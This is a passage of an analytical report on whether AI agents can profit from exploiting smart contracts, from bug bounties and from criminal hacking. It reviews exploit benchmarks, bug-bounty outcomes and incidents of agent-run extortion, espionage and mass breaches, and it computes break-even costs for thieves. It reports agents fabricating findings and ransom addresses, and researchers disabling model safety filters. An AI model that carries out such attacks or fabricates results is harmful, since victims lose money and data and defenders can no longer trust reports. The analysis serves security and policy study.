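The much larger figures from the same study come from contracts that thieves had already robbed. SCONE-bench contains 405 of them, from 2020 to 2025. Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together produced working exploits for 207 and took $550.1 million in simulation. The models may have learned some of these exploits in training, because people publish detailed accounts of the thefts. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis of thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 56% of the contracts, for up to $4.6 million.

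Two flaws account for 92% of that $4.6 million. The other 17 successes average about $22,000 each. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using one of the two big flaws, while GPT-5 took $1.12 million using the same one. Opus took more because it went after every pool of money that the flaw exposed. Agents that find the same flaws can still earn very different amounts.

Xiao and colleagues also report that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the year. Because two flaws account for so much of the total, that rate depends heavily on when models became able to exploit them. It would not be safe to project the rate forward, and the researchers expect the trend to level off. They also found that the amount stolen from a contract depended on how much money it held and had almost no relationship to its complexity. An attacker can therefore raise V by choosing richer targets.

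These totals are not profit in the sense used here, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable and so left out the cost of finding them. The number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations, but nearly all of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. That cost won't fall much unless unsuccessful searches also get cheaper.

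### Thieves, bounty hunters and owners

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) calculate what happens when a thief and an honest hunter search the same contracts with the same tools. Their agent, A1, writes an exploit, runs it on a copy of the blockchain, and uses the result to improve the next version. Across six models, it reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts and took $9.33 million in simulation. A single contract provided $8.59 million of this, or 92%.

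They model the race between thieves and bounty hunters by assuming that one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and that each scan costs $3. Finding one flaw then takes about 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. Each side finds the flaw first half the time, so it spends an average of $6,000 for each flaw it wins. A thief takes the full value of the exploit and breaks even at $6,000, while a hunter whose bounty is a tenth of that value needs an exploit worth $60,000 to break even.

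The tenfold gap follows from the assumed bounty. If owners paid half of an exploit's value, the hunter would break even at $12,000, only twice the thief's figure. A hunter and a thief who both searched by hand would face the same gap, but AI makes it matter more by letting both sides search thousands of contracts. In the paper's example, a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the matching $10,000 bounty pays for 3,300.

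Unlike the hunter, the contract's owner stands to lose the full amount. Zhou made this point to The Register, in *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), and recommended that project teams run such tools themselves instead of waiting for outsiders.

The break-even values of $6,000 for the thief and $60,000 for the hunter are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. In the tests, OpenAI's o3-pro, the best of the six models, succeeded in 54% of runs at an average cost of $3.59. With those numbers, the formula gives about $13,000 for the thief and about $132,000 for the hunter.

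Gervais and Zhou also estimate how quickly the agent has to act. In half of the 19 past thefts they studied, more than 24 days passed between the flaw appearing and the attack. If A1 with o3-pro started immediately, it had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the actual attack. After a week's delay, the chance fell to 21%, which more than doubles the break-even value.

The paper gives two figures for how common flaws must be for o3-pro to stay profitable after a 30-day delay: 0.1% of contracts in the text and 0.6% in the caption to the relevant chart. The higher figure fits the paper's assumptions better. Even with a 21% chance of success and the model's maximum payout of $20,000, one flaw per 1,000 contracts gives an expected revenue of $4.20 per scan, which is less than the cost of about $6, including overheads.

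### Newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that the company released in February 2026 with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. It measures whether agents can find, fix and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts, using about 120 flaws from 40 professional audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on exploitation, up from 31.9% for GPT-5 about six months earlier, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. Finding the flaws was harder, and the best model at it, Claude Opus 4.6, detected 45.6% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

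These scores may overstate what the agents could do with live contracts. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the test and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. Most of the audits were also old enough for the models to have seen them in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided that problem by using 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws it was graded on. But none of the 110 attempts to exploit the contracts made a profit, even though each of the five agents had six hours per contract.

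This contrasts sharply with the 56% that Xiao and colleagues reported on recent thefts, and the test conditions probably explain much of the difference. In SCONE-bench, the agents received the source code and account balances at the start, and the researchers counted the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made agents collect the information and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, which looks more like the work a real operator would need an agent to do. Their agents often spent most of the time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions. But a test of only 22 contracts can't rule out a low but profitable success rate.

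Later models did much better on a different test. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 past thefts to reproduce. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation at $2.39 per case, or $478 in total. Every contract was vulnerable, though, and the researchers told the agents what kind of flaw to exploit and which function contained it. They also turned off the models' safety filters where they could.

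The same benchmark tested detection separately, which allows a rough break-even estimate for finding and exploiting a flaw. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 37.5% of flaws at $1.30 per contract, and its exploits captured 43.7% of the available money on average. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, as Gervais and Zhou assume, and an operator pays for both stages on every contract, searching 1,000 contracts costs $3,690 and captures on average about 16% of the value of the one flaw. The flaw therefore has to be worth about $22,500 for the operator to break even. The figure is about $5,100 for DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model that catches fewer flaws but is cheaper by an even larger factor.

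The median theft in CyberChainBench was $49,000. Using either model would be profitable at that level, but the benchmark contains only contracts that attackers chose to rob. The estimate also treats detection and exploitation as independent. If agents tend to be good at both on the same contracts, the true break-even values are lower.

Claude Mythos Preview has since beaten every other model tested on an updated version of SCONE-bench, according to Anthropic. These results all predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can now do. A higher success rate would lower the break-even value, but how far depends on what the stronger models cost to run and how many flaws are left to find.

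### Costs outside the sum

The $1,738 in SCONE-bench covers only the use of the model. The table below starts from that figure and adds other costs one at a time. The $50 hourly rate comes from the 2024 paper on one-day vulnerabilities, and the 0.05% chance of punishment is The Register's estimate of how often the authorities act on cybercrime. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Cost added | Assumption | Thief's break-even value |
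|---|---|---|
| Model use | As measured | $1,738 |
| Human labour | 40 hours at $50, for the whole search | $2,738 |
| Rivals | The thief gets there first half the time | $5,476 |
| Legal risk | A 0.05% chance per theft of losing $1 million | $5,976 |
| Laundering | The thief keeps 80% of the money | $7,470 |

Labour costs matter most when the sums are small. The whole search made $218, enough to pay an expert for less than four and a half hours. Someone still has to build the agent, choose the filters and check the results. That work would cost much less per contract if the operator ran the same system every week.

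Rivals are a serious problem because they often take the whole payout. With average revenue of $1,847 and a cost of $1,738, the operator in the SCONE-bench search would have to beat rivals 94% of the time to break even. Other people reached both contracts soon after the agents found the flaws. On a public blockchain, a competitor may also see an exploit before it takes effect, copy it, and pay to have the copy processed first.

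The legal cost in the table is $500 per theft, which is more than four times the $109 gain in the experiment but small next to a $100,000 theft. At this rate, the risk of punishment should discourage small thefts more than large ones. In practice, the chance of arrest probably rises with the amount stolen, and few people would treat prison as just a financial cost. Laundering also takes a share of the proceeds, which no simulation includes.

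The simulation gives agents other advantages they wouldn't have in a real market. Each SCONE-bench agent began with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more money than most thieves have. A thief can borrow the money and repay it within the same transaction for some exploits, but not all. The copied blockchain also stands still while the agent works. On the real one, traders can withdraw their money, prices can change, and the owner can sometimes pause the contract.

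An honest bounty hunter avoids the legal and laundering costs. With the same labour and the same rivals, the hunter needs a bounty of $5,476 to break even. If the bounty is a tenth of the exploit's value, the flaw must be worth $54,760. A thief breaks even on a flaw worth $7,470, so on these assumptions the extra costs of crime reduce the gap from tenfold to about sevenfold.

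## Bug bounties as income for AI agents

In the smart contract calculations, an honest hunter only had to find a flaw before a thief did. But most bounty programmes cover ordinary websites and software, where a hunter can find a real flaw, prove it, report it properly and still earn nothing.

### From a target to a payment

A hunter starts by picking a target. HackerOne manages more than 1,950 bounty programmes, according to Red Hot Cyber, and they differ in what they allow, what they pay and how thoroughly others have already searched. An agent examines the permitted systems and produces candidate findings, many of which turn out not to be real flaws. The hunter proves a candidate with a proof of concept, which is code or a list of steps that lets someone else reproduce the flaw. HackerOne also requires a person to validate AI-assisted findings before submission, so an agent that follows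 the platform's rules can't work unattended.

The next step is triage, which GitLab, a software company, describes in *HackerOne Process*. HackerOne's triage team checks each report first. GitLab's staff then review that check and decide whether the report is out of scope, describes a feature that works as intended, duplicates an earlier report, or is "informative", a label for reports that are acknowledged but not paid. If none of these applies, staff score the flaw's severity on a standard scale and mark the report "triaged". Severity largely determines the payment.

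The chance of success in the break-even formula is therefore a product of several chances:

expected profit per candidate = (chance it is real × chance it is eligible × chance it is first × mean payout) − computing cost − checking cost

Suppose each candidate bug costs $50 in computing, and a person paid $50 an hour spends half an hour checking it. Suppose also that two in five candidates are real, 70% of the real ones are eligible for payment, and the agent is the first to report half of the eligible ones. Then 14% of candidates earn a bounty. The average bounty in HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) was $1,090, so each candidate brings in about $153 on average, for a profit of about $78 after $75 in costs.

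If more people run similar agents and the chance of being first falls from 50% to 25%, each candidate brings in $76 and makes a profit of about $1, even though the agent is as good as before. Apart from the average bounty, these numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the income is to duplicates.

### The size of the market

HackerOne's programmes paid hunters $81 million in the year to June 2025, 13% more than in the year before. They paid $89.1 million the following year, according to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026), while valid reports rose from about 84,900 to 92,194. Google awarded over $17 million through its own programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Salesforce paid over $6.2 million.

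At first, autonomous agents filed few bug bounty reports. HackerOne received 560 valid reports from them in the year to June 2025, less than 1% of the total, according to HEAL Security's *HackerOne Paid $81 In Bug Bounty With Emergence of Bionic Hackers*. Most of the flaws were superficial.

The money is also concentrated. Ten programmes paid $21.6 million of the $81 million, while the average active programme paid about $42,000 in the year. A hunter who chooses programmes at random will mostly pick small ones.

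Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what hunters receive. Sophos, a British security company, gives unusually complete figures for its own programme in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. In 2025 it offered up to $80,000 for a single flaw, but the highest reward on its three most valuable targets was $8,000. It paid $59,400 for 52 reports, or about $1,140 each. About 420 researchers took part, so the average participant earned roughly $140 for the year. Since 2017, the programme has paid for 19% of the reports it received.

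### What BountyBench measured

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to put a dollar value on what agents could do. They rebuilt 25 real open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which hunters had received bounties of $10 to $30,485. They set three tasks for each flaw: detect it, exploit it, and patch it.

In the detection task, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, but no description of the flaw. It has to write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on a version the researchers have repaired. One of the systems, Lunary, let a user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. An agent passed by deleting the project, since the same steps failed once the researchers added the check.

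In the exploitation task, the agent gets the details of the flaw and must exploit it in a specified way. In the patching task, it must change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails and the rest of the system still works.

The agents had up to three attempts at each task. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model was the best at detection, finding five of the 40 flaws (12.5%), worth $3,720. Exploiting a flaw was much easier with a description of it, and an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 67.5% of the time. Two versions of Codex patched 90% of the flaws. These models date from early 2025, so the scores are now mainly useful as history.

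Codex's tokens for the detection tasks cost about $123, a small fraction of the $3,720, but a real bounty hunter couldn't have made that money. The researchers chose systems with flaws that someone had already paid for, and spent up to tens of hours preparing each system. Nobody else was racing to report the same flaws, and an automatic checker separated the successes from the failures. A real hunter would have had to pay someone to check the findings, then wait weeks or months for triage. Memorised answers probably explain little of the result, since most of the agents' detection earnings came from flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended.

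As with smart contracts, a bounty doesn't measure what a flaw is worth to an attacker. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes this point about reward programmes generally and adds that bounties don't measure the cost of producing a valid finding either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave out the harm an attack could cause.

In 2022, Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher who had reported a zero-day in its firewall. The company later found that attackers had been exploiting the flaw before the report arrived, in a pattern that fitted Chinese foreign policy aims. It doesn't have enough evidence to connect the researcher to the attacks. But someone with a flaw like this could exploit it first and report it for a bounty afterwards, so the $20,000 would be only part of what they gained.

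### Rank, valid reports and income

XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in summer 2025. HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the flaws a hunter reports, so a hunter can rank high by reporting many modest flaws. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that XBOW's results reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, disputed criticism that the findings were basic.

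The rank was an even poorer measure of income. XBOW's *Top 1* counts nearly 1,060 submissions. Companies had fixed 130 of them and marked another 303 as triaged. Most of those 303 went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but typically don't pay for them. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent had earned less from bounties than it cost to run, although many payments were still pending.

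XBOW raised a large funding round anyway. For a company that sells security testing, a high rank is also advertising, so it can be worth having even if the bounties don't cover the cost of earning it. HackerOne later split its rankings between companies and individuals, after complaints that XBOW had a whole team behind it. XBOW was still on the company boards in July 2026.

By then XBOW had a rival in FireCompass (2026), another company that sells automated testing. FireCompass says it ran its agent on HackerOne from April to July, spending about $5,000 a month on cloud and AI computing. It reports that the agent reached third place on the US leaderboard and second place for critical findings, just ahead of XBOW. Both rankings were temporary and came from leaderboards filtered to companies and web applications, so the company's claim that its agents "reached the world's top three" overstates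 the result.

FireCompass also published the outcomes of its reports, which are more informative than the ranks. The table compares them with the outcomes for XBOW and for an agent that the hunters Joseph Thacker and JD spent five months building, as summarised by PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security.

| Agent | Reports or findings | Accepted or triaged | Duplicates | Informative or not applicable |
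|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, 2025 | about 1,060 | 433 | 208 | 245 |
| FireCompass, April–June 2026 | 150 | 19 | 58 | 55 |
| Thacker and JD, 2026 | 126 | 77, some still in triage | 35 | 14 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the operators chose different programmes and counted acceptance differently. XBOW and FireCompass also had reports still waiting for a decision.

FireCompass emphasises that, counting duplicates, programmes confirmed 77 of its 150 reports as genuine vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable measure of the agent's skill, but only 19 of those reports could earn money. The company blames the duplicates on its decision to pay for one human review shift a day instead of three, which left findings in a queue while competitors reported the same flaws.

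FireCompass doesn't say what it earned. Three months of computing at $5,000 a month comes to $15,000, or $789 for each accepted report. If all 19 had earned HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, the income would have been about $20,700, enough to cover the computing. But a reviewer paid $50 an hour for eight hours every day would add about $36,000 and raise the break-even bounty to about $2,700. FireCompass's findings were more severe than average, so they may have earned that much. Some of the 18 undecided reports may also have earned something.

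Thacker and JD's experience shows why the checking is expensive. About 80% of their agent's raw findings were false. They added a second agent to disprove the first one's results, but this only reduced the share to around 60%. At one stage, they spent 80% of their tokens trying to log in to websites.

### The flood of reports

Someone who doesn't check their findings can produce reports for almost nothing, which leaves the checking to whoever has to read them. Triage staff used to take a well-written report as a sign of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that this no longer holds, because a language model can give a false claim the same structure, vocabulary and error logs as a true one. Sophos describes a fabricated report so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the flaw.

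Proofs of concept help, but they also need checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that reports written with AI tended to be more complete but not necessarily more valid. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (the code or steps meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.1% of others.

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. During 2025 its small security team received so many false reports that the share it could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. According to LWN, a Linux news site, project leader Daniel Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but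 not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

In April 2026, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, without paying for any of them. False reports had nearly disappeared, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before the flood.

Better models are probably the main reason for the improvement, rather than the end of payments. Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they had seen the same change, and people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had, although not all of those projects had cancelled a bounty programme that winter.

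Accurate reports still take time to handle. In October 2026 curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help. The maintainers could no longer cope with these reports in private, so Stenberg accepted that attackers would have slightly more time to exploit the flaws. In November he wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a free scanning service from Anthropic had sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

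### New prices and new rules

Programmes that still pay have started to reward proof and track record more than volume. In *Raising the bar* (May 2026), GitHub began to require a working proof of concept with demonstrated impact, and replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that led to a fix but involved no significant risk. Two months later, *Next chapter* (2026) introduced separate payment rates for the public and for an invited group.

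| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. A newcomer who qualifies through low-severity flaws earns $1,750 in total for the first seven, then four times as much per flaw. But newcomers to the public programme can submit at most four reports before they have to meet HackerOne's "signal" threshold, a minimum score based on the quality of their past reports. An operator can therefore no longer file 100 reports at GitHub to see which ones earn a bounty.

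SecurityWeek reports that Google has cut many of its payments for Chrome flaws and raised rewards for Android, but expects its total bounty spending to rise in 2026. A complete chain of exploits against Chrome can still earn up to $250,000. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* explains that Google now prefers short reports with only a reproducer and the material needed to check it, which makes it much less useful to have a model write a long analysis.

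Other programmes have restricted submissions. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions. The programme for Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, excluded researchers with no track record. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limited new accounts to one report a day until their first payment, and Bugcrowd introduced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Cantina, another platform, now takes a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam and refunds if the report is honest but wrong.

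### What the rules cost

Rules like these also make honest work slower and more expensive. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether the companies that receive the reports end up better off.

The model is a race in which expert hunters and criminals search for the same severe flaws, and whoever reaches a flaw first gets the bounty or the proceeds of an attack. The company announces its bounty, hunters decide whether to take part, and then both sides choose how hard to search. A single number, the participation cost, represents all of the platform's rules, from deposits to proof requirements. Hunters join until the expected gain from searching only just covers this cost. Criminals don't use the platform, so they never pay it. The company's cost is

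cost = expected damage from attacks + expected bounties + (triage burden × total search effort by hunters)

Stricter rules drive some hunters away. That saves the company money on bounties and triage, but criminals then face less competition and are more often the first to find a bug. In the main example, raising the participation cost reduces the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, this raises the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3 units. At a triage burden of 0.4, it lowers the total cost from 16.8 to 15.7. The stricter rules save the company money overall once the triage burden exceeds about 0.21.

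These units exist only inside the model, so a company can't compare its own triage bill with the 0.21. A more useful result is that the more a breach would cost, the higher the triage burden has to be before strict rules make sense. A bank might therefore lose from rules that help a small software company. In the main example, a company that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from strict rules, because it could discourage reports more cheaply by paying less. GitHub tightened its rules and lowered its bounties at the same time.

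Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that companies can apply to their own records. The rules have certainly helped if the savings exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. For example, a company that saves $200,000 and receives two fewer such reports can be sure it gained only if a breach would cost less than $100,000. If a breach would cost more, the rules may still have helped, but the test can't confirm it.

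The model leaves out junk reports, which is a serious limitation for this question because platforms introduced most of these rules to deter spam. It counts only the honest hunters the rules drive away. It also assumes that hunters and criminals look for the same flaws, although some of the evidence the paper cites suggests they often don't. If they search in different places, losing hunters does less damage. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and under other plausible assumptions about what criminals earn, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20.

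Refundable deposits are probably better than they look when treated as just another participation cost, because they cost spammers much more than careful operators. Suppose a platform takes a $50 deposit with each report. A careful operator who loses it on 2% of reports pays an average of $1 per report, while a spammer who loses it on 90% pays $45. A limit on the number of reports doesn't distinguish between the two, at least until they have a track record. But even a refundable deposit can exclude people without the money or a suitable bank account.

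The rules may benefit hunters who stay. In the main example, each remaining expert's chance of winning a given race rises from 1.7% to 2.3% because there are fewer rivals.

### Whether the income lasts

The argument that competition among agents will drive away their bounty income starts from the limited amount that programmes pay out. At FireCompass's stated rate, one agent uses $60,000 of computing a year. Running about 1,500 such agents would cost as much as HackerOne's programmes paid out in total in the latest year, excluding the cost of reviewers. Payouts on the platform grew by 10% that year, while the number of people who can run a capable agent is growing much faster. Cheaper computing would help only temporarily, because competitors would get it too.

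Some of a bounty agent's competitors don't need to be paid. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier study of HackerOne data by Sridhar and Ng, which found that larger bounties attracted few additional reports, apparently because many researchers care more about reputation or other rewards. The doubling of reports at curl after payments ended fits that finding. Anthropic's scanner also does for free the kind of work a bounty agent would try to sell. It found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which the project rated high severity.

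However, total payouts are still rising, and severe flaws earn the most. Agents now find some of these. FireCompass says that 65 of the 101 reports with a severity rating were high or critical. A year earlier, critics of XBOW thought that agents would struggle with anything complex. Bugcrowd told Sophos that skilled hunters often find one way around an access check by hand, then use AI to look for the same mistake across all of a customer's systems. Flaws that a programme once took years to uncover can now surface within days.

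That is profitable for the first operator to reach a target, but it also uses up the supply of unreported bugs faster, and an operator who arrives a day later may find only duplicates. New code and newly listed systems replenish the supply, which is why FireCompass sent its agent to new targets first.

The pessimistic argument is convincing for minor flaws that any competent agent can find, but weaker for severe ones, where higher prices more easily cover the cost of checking. The evidence that agents can profit from severe flaws is mostly price lists, since XBOW said it was losing money and FireCompass hasn't published its income. Established hunters who add an agent to their existing work probably have the best prospects. They already check their own findings, and their track record gets them past the new limits and into the programmes that pay most.

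## Criminal hacking as income for AI agents

AI agents have done much of the breaking in during real attacks, but criminals still have to turn that access into money. There is little evidence about what happens after the break-in, and hardly any of it shows what the criminals earned.

### From access to money

Extortion is the best-known way to make money from criminal hacking. Besides encrypting a victim's files, many ransomware gangs copy the data and threaten to publish it, and some use only the threat. Most victims refuse to pay. Coveware, an American company that negotiates with extortionists for victims, found that 23% of the victims it dealt with in the third quarter of 2025 paid. When the criminals had only stolen data, 19% paid.

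Direct theft means moving money out of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, or spending the victim's credit. A newer version targets AI services. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found criminals reselling stolen access to paid AI services and running AI systems on companies' hijacked cloud accounts. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. The criminals probably earned much less than that, because few people would pay full price for stolen access that might stop working at any time.

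An intruder can also sell the stolen data, or the access itself, to other criminals. Access to a company's network often sells for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, far less than a ransom, but the seller gets paid early and leaves the buyer to deal with the victim.

Criminals then have to launder the money, which means hiding where it came from so that they can spend it. Most ransoms are paid in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. To obscure the trail, criminals move the money through many wallets and through services that mix it with other people's. Eventually they find someone who will exchange it for cash and keep a share.

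Agents have searched for victims, broken in, copied data, picked out the most damaging files, set ransoms and written the demands. One reportedly negotiated as well. No agent in the cases below laundered the proceeds.

### Extortion with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort its owners. In about a month, the criminal attacked at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. According to The Japan Times (2025), the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

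Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That describes how much of the work Claude did, but a person still started the operation, instructed the agent and stood to collect the money, so it was a supervised agent under the three degrees of autonomy.

Anthropic didn't say whether anyone paid. If the 17 victims had paid at the same rate as Coveware's, about three would have paid, and the criminal would have collected $225,000 even at the lowest demand. A month's use of a coding agent costs a tiny fraction of that. But this is a guess, and it may be too high, since some of the victims were public bodies with rules against paying.

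The evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how the criminal used its service. These records are good evidence of what the agent did, but negotiations and payments can happen where Anthropic can't see them, so the records are a poor guide to the income.

### A campaign that didn't need to make money

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

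Claude's operators also had to check its results, because it sometimes presented invalid passwords as working ones or public information as a secret discovery. Some security researchers were sceptical of the whole account because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same intruders.

The espionage campaign is evidence about how well agents break into systems, but it provides little evidence about whether using them for crime is profitable. A spy's job is largely done once the documents arrive, while an extortionist must still persuade the victim to pay and find a way to spend the money. An agent with the same skills can therefore complete more of a spy's job than of an extortionist's. A government may also accept a cost per intrusion that would ruin a criminal.

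State groups and criminals now use some of the same tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, describes a campaign in October 2026 against more than 200 organisations. The security company CrowdStrike attributed it to Vapor Panda, its name for a group it links to China. The group used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing that attackers began abusing within weeks of its release in July.

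### JadePuffer

The cloud security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the criminal behind a ransomware attack in late June 2026. Sysdig called the attack the first case of an AI agent managing an extortion operation from the initial search to delivering the ransom note, although CyberScoop reports that the agent did not carry out every step. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that the agent wrote exploit code, stole data and negotiated with the victim. The agent retried steps that failed, and at one point it rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued.

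Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address in its demand and that it didn't encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. Both details make the attack look less impressive as a business. If the address was invented, a victim who paid could have sent the money to nobody. Leaving the data unrecoverable does longer-term damage, because victims pay ransomware gangs that have a record of restoring files.

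The attack may therefore have succeeded at almost every technical stage with no chance of earning anything. V would then be zero in the break-even formula, and cheaper attempts would not make the attack profitable. Crystal Morin of Sysdig argued that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. That may be true of the intrusion, but someone with ransomware experience would have checked the address.

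The evidence is also more limited than the headlines suggested. Brandefense (2026), another security company, pointed out that the account comes from a single vendor's research team and that no government agency or other independent body has confirmed it. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) doesn't dispute that the attack happened, but argues that it didn't deserve so much alarm.

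### A hundred breaches for $5,000

On 25 September 2026, a hacker set a group of AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and left them to work on their own. Over the next few weeks, the agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The researchers who discovered the campaign estimated its model costs at about $5,000, according to a Reuters report cited in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

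The best public figure for what criminal access costs with an agent is about $50 per breach. Each attempt cost about $4.17 and roughly one in twelve succeeded, so the average breach had to bring in that much to cover the use of the models. By comparison, FireCompass spent about $789 on computing for each report that a bounty programme accepted. The two agents may not differ much in skill, but a criminal can also attack organisations that don't invite testing, including the many companies that have never looked for their own flaws.

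The researchers didn't report any proceeds, so the profit depends on what the hacker could earn from 100 breaches. Suppose the hacker spent 40 hours on the campaign, with their time valued at $50 an hour, sold access to some of the companies for $1,000 each, and kept 80% after laundering. The total costs would be $7,000 and each sale would bring in $800, so the hacker would need nine sales to make a profit. That seems achievable but isn't certain. A breached website may be cut off from the company's internal network, so few buyers would pay $1,000 for it. Breaking into 100 companies in a few weeks also attracts attention, and the access is worth nothing once the victims notice.

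A different attack in October did take money from its victims. According to the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, an autonomous model attacked its systems for 48 hours straight. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, with losses of up to $1,700 per person. Neither the total stolen nor the attackers' costs are public.

### Google's first fully automated attack

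Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran without a person at any stage of the intrusion. The analysts found a system on an exposed server and named it exploit_agent. It combined several agents and language models (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system studied new patches to work out which flaws they fixed, wrote exploits for those flaws, and used them on machines that hadn't yet been patched.

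The code had comments in Russian, and data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google didn't name a group or state. The server held data stolen from victims, so some of the break-ins evidently worked, but Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many.

This was at least the third case in 15 months to be described as "end to end", after Anthropic's extortion case and JadePuffer, though each claim puts the end at a different point. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Bernardone (2026), in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, that this was the first case Google had identified of an attacker using automation to find a flaw, write the exploit and gain access with it. The attack was more autonomous than the earlier cases, but the automation covered less of the operation. The report gives no sign that the agents sold the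 stolen data or demanded anything for it.

One script on the server deleted the tools that rival intruders had left on a compromised machine. Criminals with agents evidently compete for victims, as bounty hunters compete for unreported flaws. A second intruder can lower the value of a break-in that the first has already spent money on.

On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. Google also saw hundreds of supposed exploits for these flaws appear within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. But a criminal with an automated system can test them all with little effort, so a high failure rate hinders attackers less than it used to.

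### Criminals use agents

The cases leave little doubt that some criminals use agents, but it is harder to say how many. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the company could assume that all attackers now use AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This includes people who only ask a chatbot to improve a phishing email. The same research describes a much more autonomous operation, in which agents took over a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a large-scale campaign to steal passwords, all in under six hours.

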